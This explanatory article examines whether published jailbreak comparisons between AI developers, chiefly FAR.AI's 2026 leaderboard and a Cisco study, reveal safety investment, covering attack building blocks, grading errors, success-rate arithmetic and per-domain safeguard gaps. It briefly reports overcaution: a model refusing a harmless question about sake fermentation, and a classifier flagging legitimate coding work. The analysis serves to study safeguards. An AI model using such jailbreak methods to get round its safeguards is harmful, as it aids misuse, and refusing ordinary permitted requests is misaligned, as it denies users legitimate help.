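# Jailbreak Robustness Comparisons Between AI Developers as Evidence of Safety Investment

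## What jailbreak comparisons measure and what is inferred from them

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Researchers, security firms and government institutes run jailbreaks against models from different developers and publish how often they work. The gaps between models can be very large. When the nonprofit FAR.AI ran one set of known attacks against four developers' models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak at $58 for the weakest model and above $14,000 for the two strongest. Testers and readers often take such gaps as signs of how much each company spends on safety, or how much it cares. They may well be right in particular cases, but inferring this from a success rate requires several further claims.

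The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's user. In prompt injection, a related problem, an attacker usually plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. Some of the clearest public figures on repeated attempts come from prompt injection tests, and the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks.

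### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's own computers, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The developer can therefore put safeguards at several points between the user and a harmful answer. Some are in the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. They can also filter dangerous material out of its training data. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the governance research organisation GovAI, lists both practices alongside monitoring, access control and testing before release.

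Developers run classifiers alongside the model, which are separate models that screen the user's input, the model's reasoning before it answers, or the answer itself, and can block any of them. A refusal caused by a classifier is an API-level block, and the model itself might have answered. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how developers can also flag, warn, restrict or ban the account of a user who keeps triggering an input filter.

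Developers stack these layers so that an attack that gets past one faces the next, an approach they call defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says this approach strengthens overall protection, but also reports that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's figures, that companies hosting a model can add defences beyond its training and usually do. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can run it without added defences such as classifiers, and can retrain it not to refuse. Comparing a hosted model with an open one therefore partly means comparing two ways of releasing a model.

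### How a test works

A test needs harmful requests, attacks, target models and a grader.

The requests should be ones that the developer intends the model to refuse, but test sets don't always meet this condition. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activity. A model that answers requests its developer allows gets a bad score for behaving as intended.

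The attacks wrap or rewrite the requests. A static attack stays the same regardless of the model's replies, while an adaptive attack changes in response to them. Timm and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker sees the target's reply, so a rewrite by another AI model still counts as static if that model never receives the reply. Adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, but Timm and colleagues left them out of their comparison because each one needs a search against the live target, which makes them cost much more to run.

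To define a target, testers choose a model, a version, a route of access and settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, according to Timm and colleagues, so two teams can get different results from the same model if they use different reasoning settings.

Finally, the grader determines what counts as a success. The crudest kind searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and records a success if it finds none. A more careful kind uses a second AI model to judge whether the answer helps with the request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tried both kinds on eight attacks against three open models. For an attack that translated requests into languages with little training data, the phrase search counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while the AI grader counted 4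 (2.7%). When the researchers read one model's 50 answers, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

### Attack success rate and the unit of counting

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, but testers differ on what counts as one attack. They may count each attempt, each request (successful if any attempt at it worked), or each conversation, which can run over many turns. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates, despite the name, generally give the share of successful requests.

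Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate is 5% by attempt. By request, it is 50% if the successes fall on 50 different requests, but 5% if they all fall on the same five. FAR.AI's main figures use a third unit, the universal jailbreak, which is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues set the threshold at more than 75% of requests.

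Researchers have compared attack success rates based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival on the same model. Huang and colleagues' attack had 392 responses per request to pick from, while the rival had one. Developers also report their results differently. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic gave prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and that Google published no such test for its Gemini 3 models.

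The effect of repeated attempts has a simple formula, on one strong assumption. Let each attempt succeed with probability p, and let the attempts be independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Take two models, A with a per-attempt rate of 1% and B with a rate of 5%.

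| Attempts (k) | Model A (p = 1%) | Model B (p = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 87.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

A single jailbreak attempt is five times as likely to succeed against model B (5%) as against model A (1%). After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 99% for B and 63% for A, so B looks only about 1.6 times as weak. The gap in percentage points is widest at around 40 attempts and has almost disappeared by 500, though neither model has changed. The average number of attempts needed for a first success is 20 for B and 100 for A, regardless of when the tester stops. That is one reason to measure the time or money it takes to break a model.

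Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would rise to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100.

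The most likely reason is that some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. A hypothetical model C might never comply with half of the requests and comply one time in ten with the rest. Attacks on C would succeed on 5% of attempts on average, the same as for B, but on no more than 50% of requests, however many attempts the attacker makes. C would look worse than A at one attempt (5% against 1%) but better at 100 (50% against 63%). Changing only the number of attempts can therefore reverse a ranking.

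Chouldechova and colleagues observed this mechanism in two versions of Meta's Llama 2. When they increased the randomness of the models' word choices, the average success rate of a single try stayed near 20% across most settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because more requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. In another experiment, they gave the smaller Llama 2 model harmful requests 50 times each, with high randomness and no jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader.

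Attempts also depend on one another because of what attackers and developers do. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, which raises the odds that later attempts succeed. When an attacker keeps rewording a single idea, all the versions tend to fail together. A developer that bans accounts after repeated blocks ends the sequence early, and a test run from a protected research account would not measure that effect.

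### Safety investment and safety culture

Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer spends, and the usefulness it gives up, to make its models safer. An accountant could in principle estimate most of it. Safety culture is harder to define. The term dates from the inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide for the British rail industry, says there is no universal definition.

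An established definition of safety culture comes from nuclear power. In *Safety Culture* (1991), an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance calls for. The agency's later wording, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, refers to protection and safety in general instead of nuclear plants, so it applies fairly easily to an AI company. ONR's *Safety Culture*, from the UK nuclear regulator, emphasises that the organisation's norms consistently put safety ahead of competing goals.

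The IAEA group lists resources as only one of five requirements at the level of company policy, alongside a statement of safety policy, clear management structures, self-regulation and commitment. The group also said that good practices are not enough if staff apply them mechanically, and it expected all organisations that read its description to reply that they were already doing all this.

### From a success rate to a judgement about a company

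Judging a company's culture from jailbreak test results takes three steps: inferring the strength of its deployed safeguards from the measured rate, its investment from the strength of those safeguards, and its culture from that investment.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for inferring strength from success rates: the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the estimates must be accurate. Rates measured over different numbers of tries fail the first condition, just as it makes no sense to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Even when the quantities are comparable, grading errors can create a false difference between models. In one of their examples, jailbreaks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. But the grader makes more false alarms on the first model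 and misses more real successes on the second, so the measured success rates are 60% for the first and 46% for the second.

The rate also depends on the set-up. VentureBeat reported that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded at least once within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. A comparison that used only one of these figures would give a very different picture of the model depending on which it used.

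*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explicitly infers investment from robustness. FAR.AI argues there that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that competitors already run defences against each of them. It concludes, "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also attributes most of the progress to effort and investment. He says that more capable models were only a little more robust in data from a public competition. His better evidence comes from a single model, which his team took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. A difference in general capability cannot explain that gap.

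This is a good reason to think that targeted work matters a great deal. It also means that a result for biological misuse reflects work on biological misuse, and the company may have done little about other kinds. The strength of a developer's defences also doesn't show how much it spent, since copying a published defence may give similar protection for far less money than inventing it.

The inference from investment to culture is the weakest. A company may pay for strong classifiers because a regulator, a large customer or its own lawyers insist on them, and a company with careful staff may lack the computing power to run them. The IAEA group thought that attitudes produce tangible signs, and robust safeguards could be one. But it looked for signs in many places, including audits, rewards and sanctions, lines of authority and how managers respond when staff raise questions.

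Attack selection, model age, product policy and patching speed could each produce a gap between two companies that invest equally and have much the same culture. The testers may have happened to choose attacks that suit one model's weaknesses. One company's model may have come out before developers knew of an attack or a defence, and the other's after. Companies also draw the line between acceptable and forbidden help in different places, which can change the measured success rate of attacks. A developer that quickly blocks each attack it hears about has an advantage, even if its model is no better against new ones. Product policy and patching speed are only partly rivals to investment as explanations, since turning away customers and keeping engineers on call both cost a company money.

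## One set of known attacks run against four developers' models

FAR.AI released its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. One team ran the same attacks and requests, with the same grader, against the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, the company formed when SpaceX absorbed xAI. The team also tested three slightly older models and finished all the testing within three weeks. This shared setup removes many of the differences in method that spoil comparisons between separate studies. The team still found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the flagship models and none for the other two.

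### Building the attacks and the requests

Timm and colleagues assembled their attacks from 67 building blocks. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document. Another 21 add context or pressure, such as a false claim of authority. Seventeen disguise the content by encoding the text or turning it into an image, and the last 6 are fixed follow-up messages sent after the model's first reply.

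Most of the ideas came from papers, code repositories and online forums, and the team added a few of its own. The team usually rewrote well-known prompts instead of copying them, because developers tend to block their exact wording. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that many of the most effective techniques are like social engineering of a rather credulous person. Most techniques work only when combined with others.

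The building blocks can form more than 100 million valid attacks, so the team tested a sample of 1,500. A computer assembled 1,000 of them at random. A single experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) designed the other 500, favouring blocks that tend to work in practice. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly, which kept the red-teamer from just refining one favourite strategy.

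The team paired these attacks with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests ask for specific technical content without stating a purpose. The team wanted these to be harmful however an attacker might phrase them. Experts from two outside firms reviewed them and agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with legitimate industrial uses. The other half are less technical and openly harmful, and outside experts did not review them.

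These requests are much more clearly off limits than those in the older set that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. The team first sent each request ten times with no jailbreak. None of the four flagship models complied with any of the 180 openly harmful requests. Of the 180 technical ones, Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. The team also asked each model whether a responsible assistant should refuse the request. The answer was yes in all but one of 1,440 cases, counting blocked questions as yes.

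### The filter and the grader

Running every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so the team used a three-stage filter. It applied the filter separately to each pairing of a model and a domain:

1. The team tried each attack on 8 of the domain's requests and kept it if at least 4 worked.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 different requests and kept those that worked on at least 12.
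3. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 (75%).

The filter probably excluded few real universal jailbreaks, because an attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8.

A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers. It scored how fully each answer complied, how relevant it was to the attacker's goal, and how many harmful details it contained from a list the team had prepared for that request. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three tests. This is much stricter than searching for refusal phrases, and it should exclude answers that sound cooperative but contain only safety advice.

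FAR.AI's own red-teamers then labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader agreed with them on 89.0%. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. These figures slightly overstate the grader's accuracy, because the team took a second, blind look only at the 84 answers on which grader and human had disagreed, which could only raise agreement. Before that review, the grader had missed 28.5% of the jailbreaks.

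A miss rate this high means that the published counts are probably too low. Timm and colleagues argue that it does not affect the comparison between models, and they have good evidence for two of them, because the grader missed similar shares of the real jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). They could not estimate a miss rate for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, because the final labels for 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no jailbreaks. They also did not check the grader on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5. Still, a grader that missed even half of the real successes could hardly reduce hundreds of universal jailbreaks to none, and the absence of jailbreaks among those 200 answers suggests that the older Claude and GPT models were hard to break.

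### Universal jailbreaks found

Timm and colleagues counted an attack once for a model if it was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert-guided attacks (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert-guided attacks were also more likely to work in several domains at once. But the expert did not discover new kinds of weakness. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, success rates for random and expert-guided attacks followed nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean the same order).

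The zeros are informative because the other models' shares are so high. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the true share among all such attacks is very likely below about 0.3%. Grok 4.5's share is at least 21 times that limit, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is at least 6 times. If the 500 expert-guided attacks represent what a skilled person would try, the corresponding multiples are about 130 and 77.

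Small differences in the setup do not explain the gap. The team screened the two strongest models at a medium reasoning level and the two weakest at a high one, which should have made the strong models easier to break. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a tighter limit on answer length, which could only have reduced the amount of harmful content detected.

Model age does not explain it either, at least over one generation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also had no universal jailbreaks in either set. SpaceXAI's newer model improved only in biology, where ten of the red-teamer's attacks were universal on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and it had more overall in the random set.

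### Two ways of putting a price on a jailbreak

The leaderboard's best-known figures are in dollars, and Timm and colleagues calculated them in two ways.

The simpler method divides what the team spent testing a model with random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Multiplying each figure by the number of jailbreaks gives total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Gemini's cost per jailbreak is 4.8 times as high partly because the team found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks in Grok, and partly because testing Gemini cost about 1.4 times as much.

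That last factor, the cost of each attempt, depends on the model's API price and on how much text goes in and comes out, so it doesn't measure safety. If a developer doubled its prices and changed nothing else, its model would look twice as hard to break. Counting attacks avoids this problem. On average, one random attack in 16 was universal on Grok 4.5, compared with one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

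The second method estimates what an attacker would spend to find just one universal jailbreak. The imagined attacker draws attacks from the pool in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker confirms the attack on a larger sample of 103, and stops at the first one that passes. Timm and colleagues chose 103 so that the test would wrongly accept an attack with a true success rate of 75% only 5% of the time, but would accept one with a rate of 85% about 80% of the time. The expected cost is

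c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R

c is the average price of an attempt, and s is the average chance that an attack passes the first screen. The part in square brackets is therefore the average number of attempts per attack. V is the number of attacks in the pool, and W is the expected number that would pass both the screen and the confirmation, so V / W is how many attacks the attacker goes through before one passes. R corrects for near-duplicates.

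Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, one attack in ten passes the screen, and 20 attacks in a pool of 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker tries 50 attacks at 17.5 attempts per attack, so the 875 attempts cost $87.50. If R is 2, the estimate doubles to $175.

Timm and colleagues calculate R by comparing the building blocks of each pair of attacks, leaving out any blocks that every attack shares. The overlap between two attacks is the number of blocks they have in common divided by the number that appear in either. If two attacks have four blocks each and share two, their overlap is 2/6, or one third. For ten successful attacks, R is 1 if they have nothing in common and 10 if they are all copies of one idea, in which case the model counts as having one weakness.

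Counting copies of the same attack only once makes sense as a measure of how many separate vulnerabilities a developer would have to fix. It is less convincing as an estimate of an attacker's effort, because someone drawing at random from this pool is as likely to pick one of ten copies as one of ten distinct attacks.

The second method gives these estimates by domain:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
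|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is above $14,200 in every domain.

The two methods can give very different results. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses the simple average to put the price of a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 at $24 in its weakest domain, cyber. By the second method, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which the team found any jailbreaks. The simple average counts every successful attack in full, including near-copies and those that barely reached 75%. The second method includes the cost of duplicates and of the larger confirmation sample. It also discounts borderline attacks, so one with a measured success rate of exactly 75%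 counts as only a little over a third of a jailbreak. Many similar or borderline successes in cyber would explain the reversal.

The simple average for cyber, $24, is lower than the overall $58 because a jailbreak that works in three domains counts three times in the domain figures but only once in the overall figure. The launch post incorrectly says that $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain". The technical report shows no universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 in biology, and most of the successful random attacks were universal in only one domain.

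The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. When the team found nothing, W was close to zero and the formula gave an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore set W to about 3, the highest expected number of successes compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing none. They conclude that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would probably have to spend at least that much to find it by this method.

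The bound seems to be one common ceiling, so it should not be taken as a measurement of any particular model. It is identical for all four models in biology, although the formula includes each model's own price per attempt. It also stays between $13,900 and $14,200 as the first screen varies from 0 to 30 requests. Under the formula, dropping the screen should raise the cost sharply, because the attacker would then make 103 attempts on every attack instead of 8 on most of them.

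FAR.AI claims a more than hundredfold spread by comparing $58, from the simple method, with a bound from the second method. When the second method is used for both, the two strongest models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exception is biology, where there is no measurable difference.

The ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues varied the screen, the 75% threshold and the other settings, the order of the models never changed. Without the first screen, Grok 4.5's estimates rose to between $719 and $954 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to between $1,900 and $6,200, still well below the bound. All these estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

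### The exception of biology

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four flagship models. Judged by that result alone, the four companies appear to protect their models about equally well.

Some of this may be due to the grader, which was least sensitive in biology, where it missed a third of the real jailbreaks. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. But the misses can't be spread that evenly. The grader missed 27% in explosives, which by the same reasoning would also keep every attack below the threshold, yet the team found universal jailbreaks there on both of the weaker models. The biology counts may well be too low, but there is separate evidence that the defences are real.

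This evidence comes from the test without jailbreaks, in which Timm and colleagues recorded the rate of API-level blocks. For the technical requests, Claude Fable 5's rate was 100% in every domain. The other three models had these rates:

| Model | Biological | Cyber | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.6% | 80.6% | 2.8% | 19.9% | 5.6% |
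| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.2% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.6% | 0% | 38.9% | 2.8% | 0% |

Google and SpaceXAI can clearly put a filter in front of a model, since they do so in biology about as thoroughly as OpenAI. In cyber, however, OpenAI's system blocked four fifths of the requests, while theirs blocked none. Such filters don't explain all the differences in robustness. In chemistry, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same low block rate of 2.8%, but only Gemini had universal jailbreaks. OpenAI must have had some other protection there, either in the model's training or in monitors that act after it starts to answer.

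Gleave gives several reasons for the head start in biology. All the developers started there, and their voluntary commitments focused on it. Safeguards also need about a year of testing and refinement before they are good enough for a public product. Harmful and harmless content are also somewhat easier to separate in biology than in chemistry, where the names of the weapons are public and the sensitive part, manufacturing, has many legitimate uses. He suspects that chemical, nuclear and explosives risks were never a top priority at some companies, but says he does not know what happened inside them.

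Developers can also make their models more robust by having them refuse more requests than necessary. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to an older model. Few customers will leave over that, but similarly broad restrictions on cybersecurity would interfere with ordinary programming, which brings in much of these companies' revenue.

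These results make it hard to justify treating the leaderboard as a ranking of whole companies. Google's model resisted every random attack in one domain but failed against several in each of the others, though the management and presumably the culture were the same. The results fit much better with the narrower claim that Google and SpaceXAI had put serious work into biological safeguards and had not yet done the same elsewhere. That is still a criticism, since both companies had the basic technique and were selling models that could help with the other kinds of harm.

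### The argument from defences that peers already use

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. To meet it, a developer must run reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces practical help in the five domains. A developer can meet the standard and still have an insecure model, but FAR.AI treats failure to meet it as proof that the developer has fallen behind the state of the art.

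FAR.AI points out that competitors already run defences against these attacks. It argues that stopping them doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, because the attacks are cheap and use mostly public ideas, and because those competitors have described their defences publicly. It concludes that these are failures that "better engineering and reasonable investment would have stopped", and suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

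Timm and colleagues would supplement the usual layers of defence with classifiers that read the model's internal signals. If Gleave could have only one layer, he would choose a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and answer, because even a jailbroken model usually writes in plain words the harmful thing it is about to do.

The argument is a good answer to the excuse that nobody knows how to do better, but it is weaker evidence of how much a company is spending. According to Timm and colleagues, the strongest safeguards, which Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to deploy by mid-2025, appear to result from more than a year of repeated work. A company that started late could be spending just as much in July 2026 and still fail. A failure therefore shows that the developer had done too little work by that date, and the developer is responsible for starting late, but the result doesn't show whether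 it is now catching up or not trying.

An Anthropic spokesperson told a journalist that the findings reflected "sustained investment" in safeguards. But government pressure may explain some of Claude Fable 5's resistance to cyber jailbreaks, although Claude Opus 4.8 had no universal jailbreaks either. According to the security company F5, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 over a narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic took the model offline. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier for requests about software vulnerabilities, which also flags some legitimate coding work. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

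FAR.AI also had earlier dealings with some of the companies it ranked. It reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve its safeguards, and that both OpenAI and Google made fixes after its findings. There is no sign that this biased the scoring, but a company whose models FAR.AI's red-teamers have already attacked may have fixed the weaknesses those red-teamers know best. Its advantage would then be smaller against attackers who use other methods. The result would still be meaningful, because arranging such tests is a form of safety investment.

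Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the same journalist that the results should not be taken as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. SpaceXAI and OpenAI did not reply to the journalist.

Shah's criticism of the scoring has merit, because every request counts equally and the grader checks whether an answer is detailed and relevant, not whether it is correct or would help an attacker. Jailbroken models sometimes give worse answers. Gleave cites an ETH Zurich study in which accuracy on mathematics fell by up to 92%, but also recent Anthropic work that found almost no loss in newer models. The evidence against Gemini is weakest in chemistry, where the outside experts disagreed most and the grader's false alarm rate was highest, at 7.6%. In cyber, the grader raised no false alarms on the answers checked by hand,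 and universal jailbreaks worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro there too. Differences in severity are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Developers do not agree on severity. Gleave says that FAR.AI reported what it considered a serious universal jailbreak to one company, which replied that fixing it was not on its roadmap. Another company treated the same kind of finding as its top priority. This is closer to evidence about safety culture than the leaderboard's numbers are, but it is an anecdote and he does not name the companies. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale would grade a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

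The leaderboard's narrow range of attacks matters most for the two models that passed. All the attacks were static, and adaptive attacks are most useful against well-defended models like these. Gleave says that with enough effort his team can still find a universal jailbreak for each of these models. The standard also consists of defences that leading companies already run, so some of them were likely to pass. The zeros show that Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with a large family of known attacks, but not which of the two is ahead.

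The team sent all its prompts directly through the developers' APIs. It did not test the companies' apps, AI agents that use tools, or the banning of suspicious accounts. A company that relies heavily on bans would get little credit for them here. Gleave thinks leaving out bans matters little for now, because people can easily buy or open new accounts.

FAR.AI left some attacks out of the public report and removed details of others. This keeps the attacks from spreading but makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test. Governments, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version.

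The choice of four American companies also affects how bad the weaker two look. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft the harmful requests for the leaderboard. The two tests used different methods, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably not come last if the leaderboard covered more developers.

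Later results from another tester suggest that the gap between Google and OpenAI has lasted into newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt, which may run over several turns, gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 that chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon's figure for biological weapons was 6.2%, so this test does not show the clear advantage in biology that FAR.AI found for Google's older model.

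## How the choice of attack and scoring changes the ranking

FAR.AI's ranking of models stayed the same when the team varied its thresholds, but all its attacks came from one pool of static jailbreaks. Other testers have used different attacks and scoring methods, and some of them ranked the same companies differently.

The choice of attack can reverse which of two models looks safer. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version of it that had extra safety training. Each attack got up to ten tries at each of 200 harmful requests. When another AI model kept rewriting the request in response to the target's answers, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests for the original and 75% for the safety-trained version. Ready-made templates worked about equally well on both (86% and 83%). But a gradient-based attack, which needs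 access to the model's weights, succeeded on 36% of requests for the original and 67% for the safety-trained version. A tester who used only the gradient-based attack would conclude that the developer had done no extra safety work, or that the work had done harm.

### One prompt or a whole conversation

In May 2026 the networking company Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in two ways. In the single-turn test, the attacker sends one prompt and gets one answer. Each model faced 2,006 of these prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker continues the conversation and can adapt, for example by reframing a refused request, adopting a persona or escalating gradually. Each model faced an average of about 466 of these attacks.

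Single-turn success rates ran from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. These nine models include all those that moved most:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
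| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

When the attacks changed from single prompts to conversations, Nova 2 Lite went from fourth worst of the 15 models to best. Gemini 3 Pro fell from mid-table to second worst, and GPT-5.4 fell from close to the top to tenth. The order of Google and Amazon also reversed, because Gemini 3 Pro did better than every Nova model on single prompts but much worse than all of them in conversation.

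Amazon's results are odd because extra turns should not make an attack harder, since an attacker with a whole conversation could always open with the single-turn prompt. If the two tests used the same requests, opening prompts and unit of counting, the multi-turn rate could not be much lower. Nova Lite's rate fell by 35 percentage points, so the tests must differ in more than the number of turns. Conley and Chang say they chose prompts partly for their high success rates, which may have made the single-turn set unusually hard for models to resist. They also count multi-turn success by attack, and conversations average nearly five attacks, so a conversation that ends in success can include several failures.

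Small differences in the multi-turn ranking mean little. With 466 attacks, a measured rate of 12% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Six of the models fall between 11.16% and 13.53%. The real margin is probably wider, since attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent and each model took part in only about 97 conversations.

Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, the largest change within a single model. xAI's model was far harder to break than Google's with reasoning on, but easier with it off. This difference doesn't require xAI to have become more careful, although xAI did choose to sell a version without reasoning. OpenAI's models also differed among themselves. GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often in multi-turn conversations as the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%) and GPT-5.4 Nano (12.61%). It seems unlikely that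 OpenAI put more safety work into the smaller models than into its flagship. Small models may be worse at following a long, deceptive conversation to the attacker's goal.

The topics tested also matter. In the single-turn test, attacks succeeded most often when they requested hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) or specialised advice (23.18%). A company could reasonably let its model swear, but Conley and Chang would count each instance as a successful attack. They tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might add. They also took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them.

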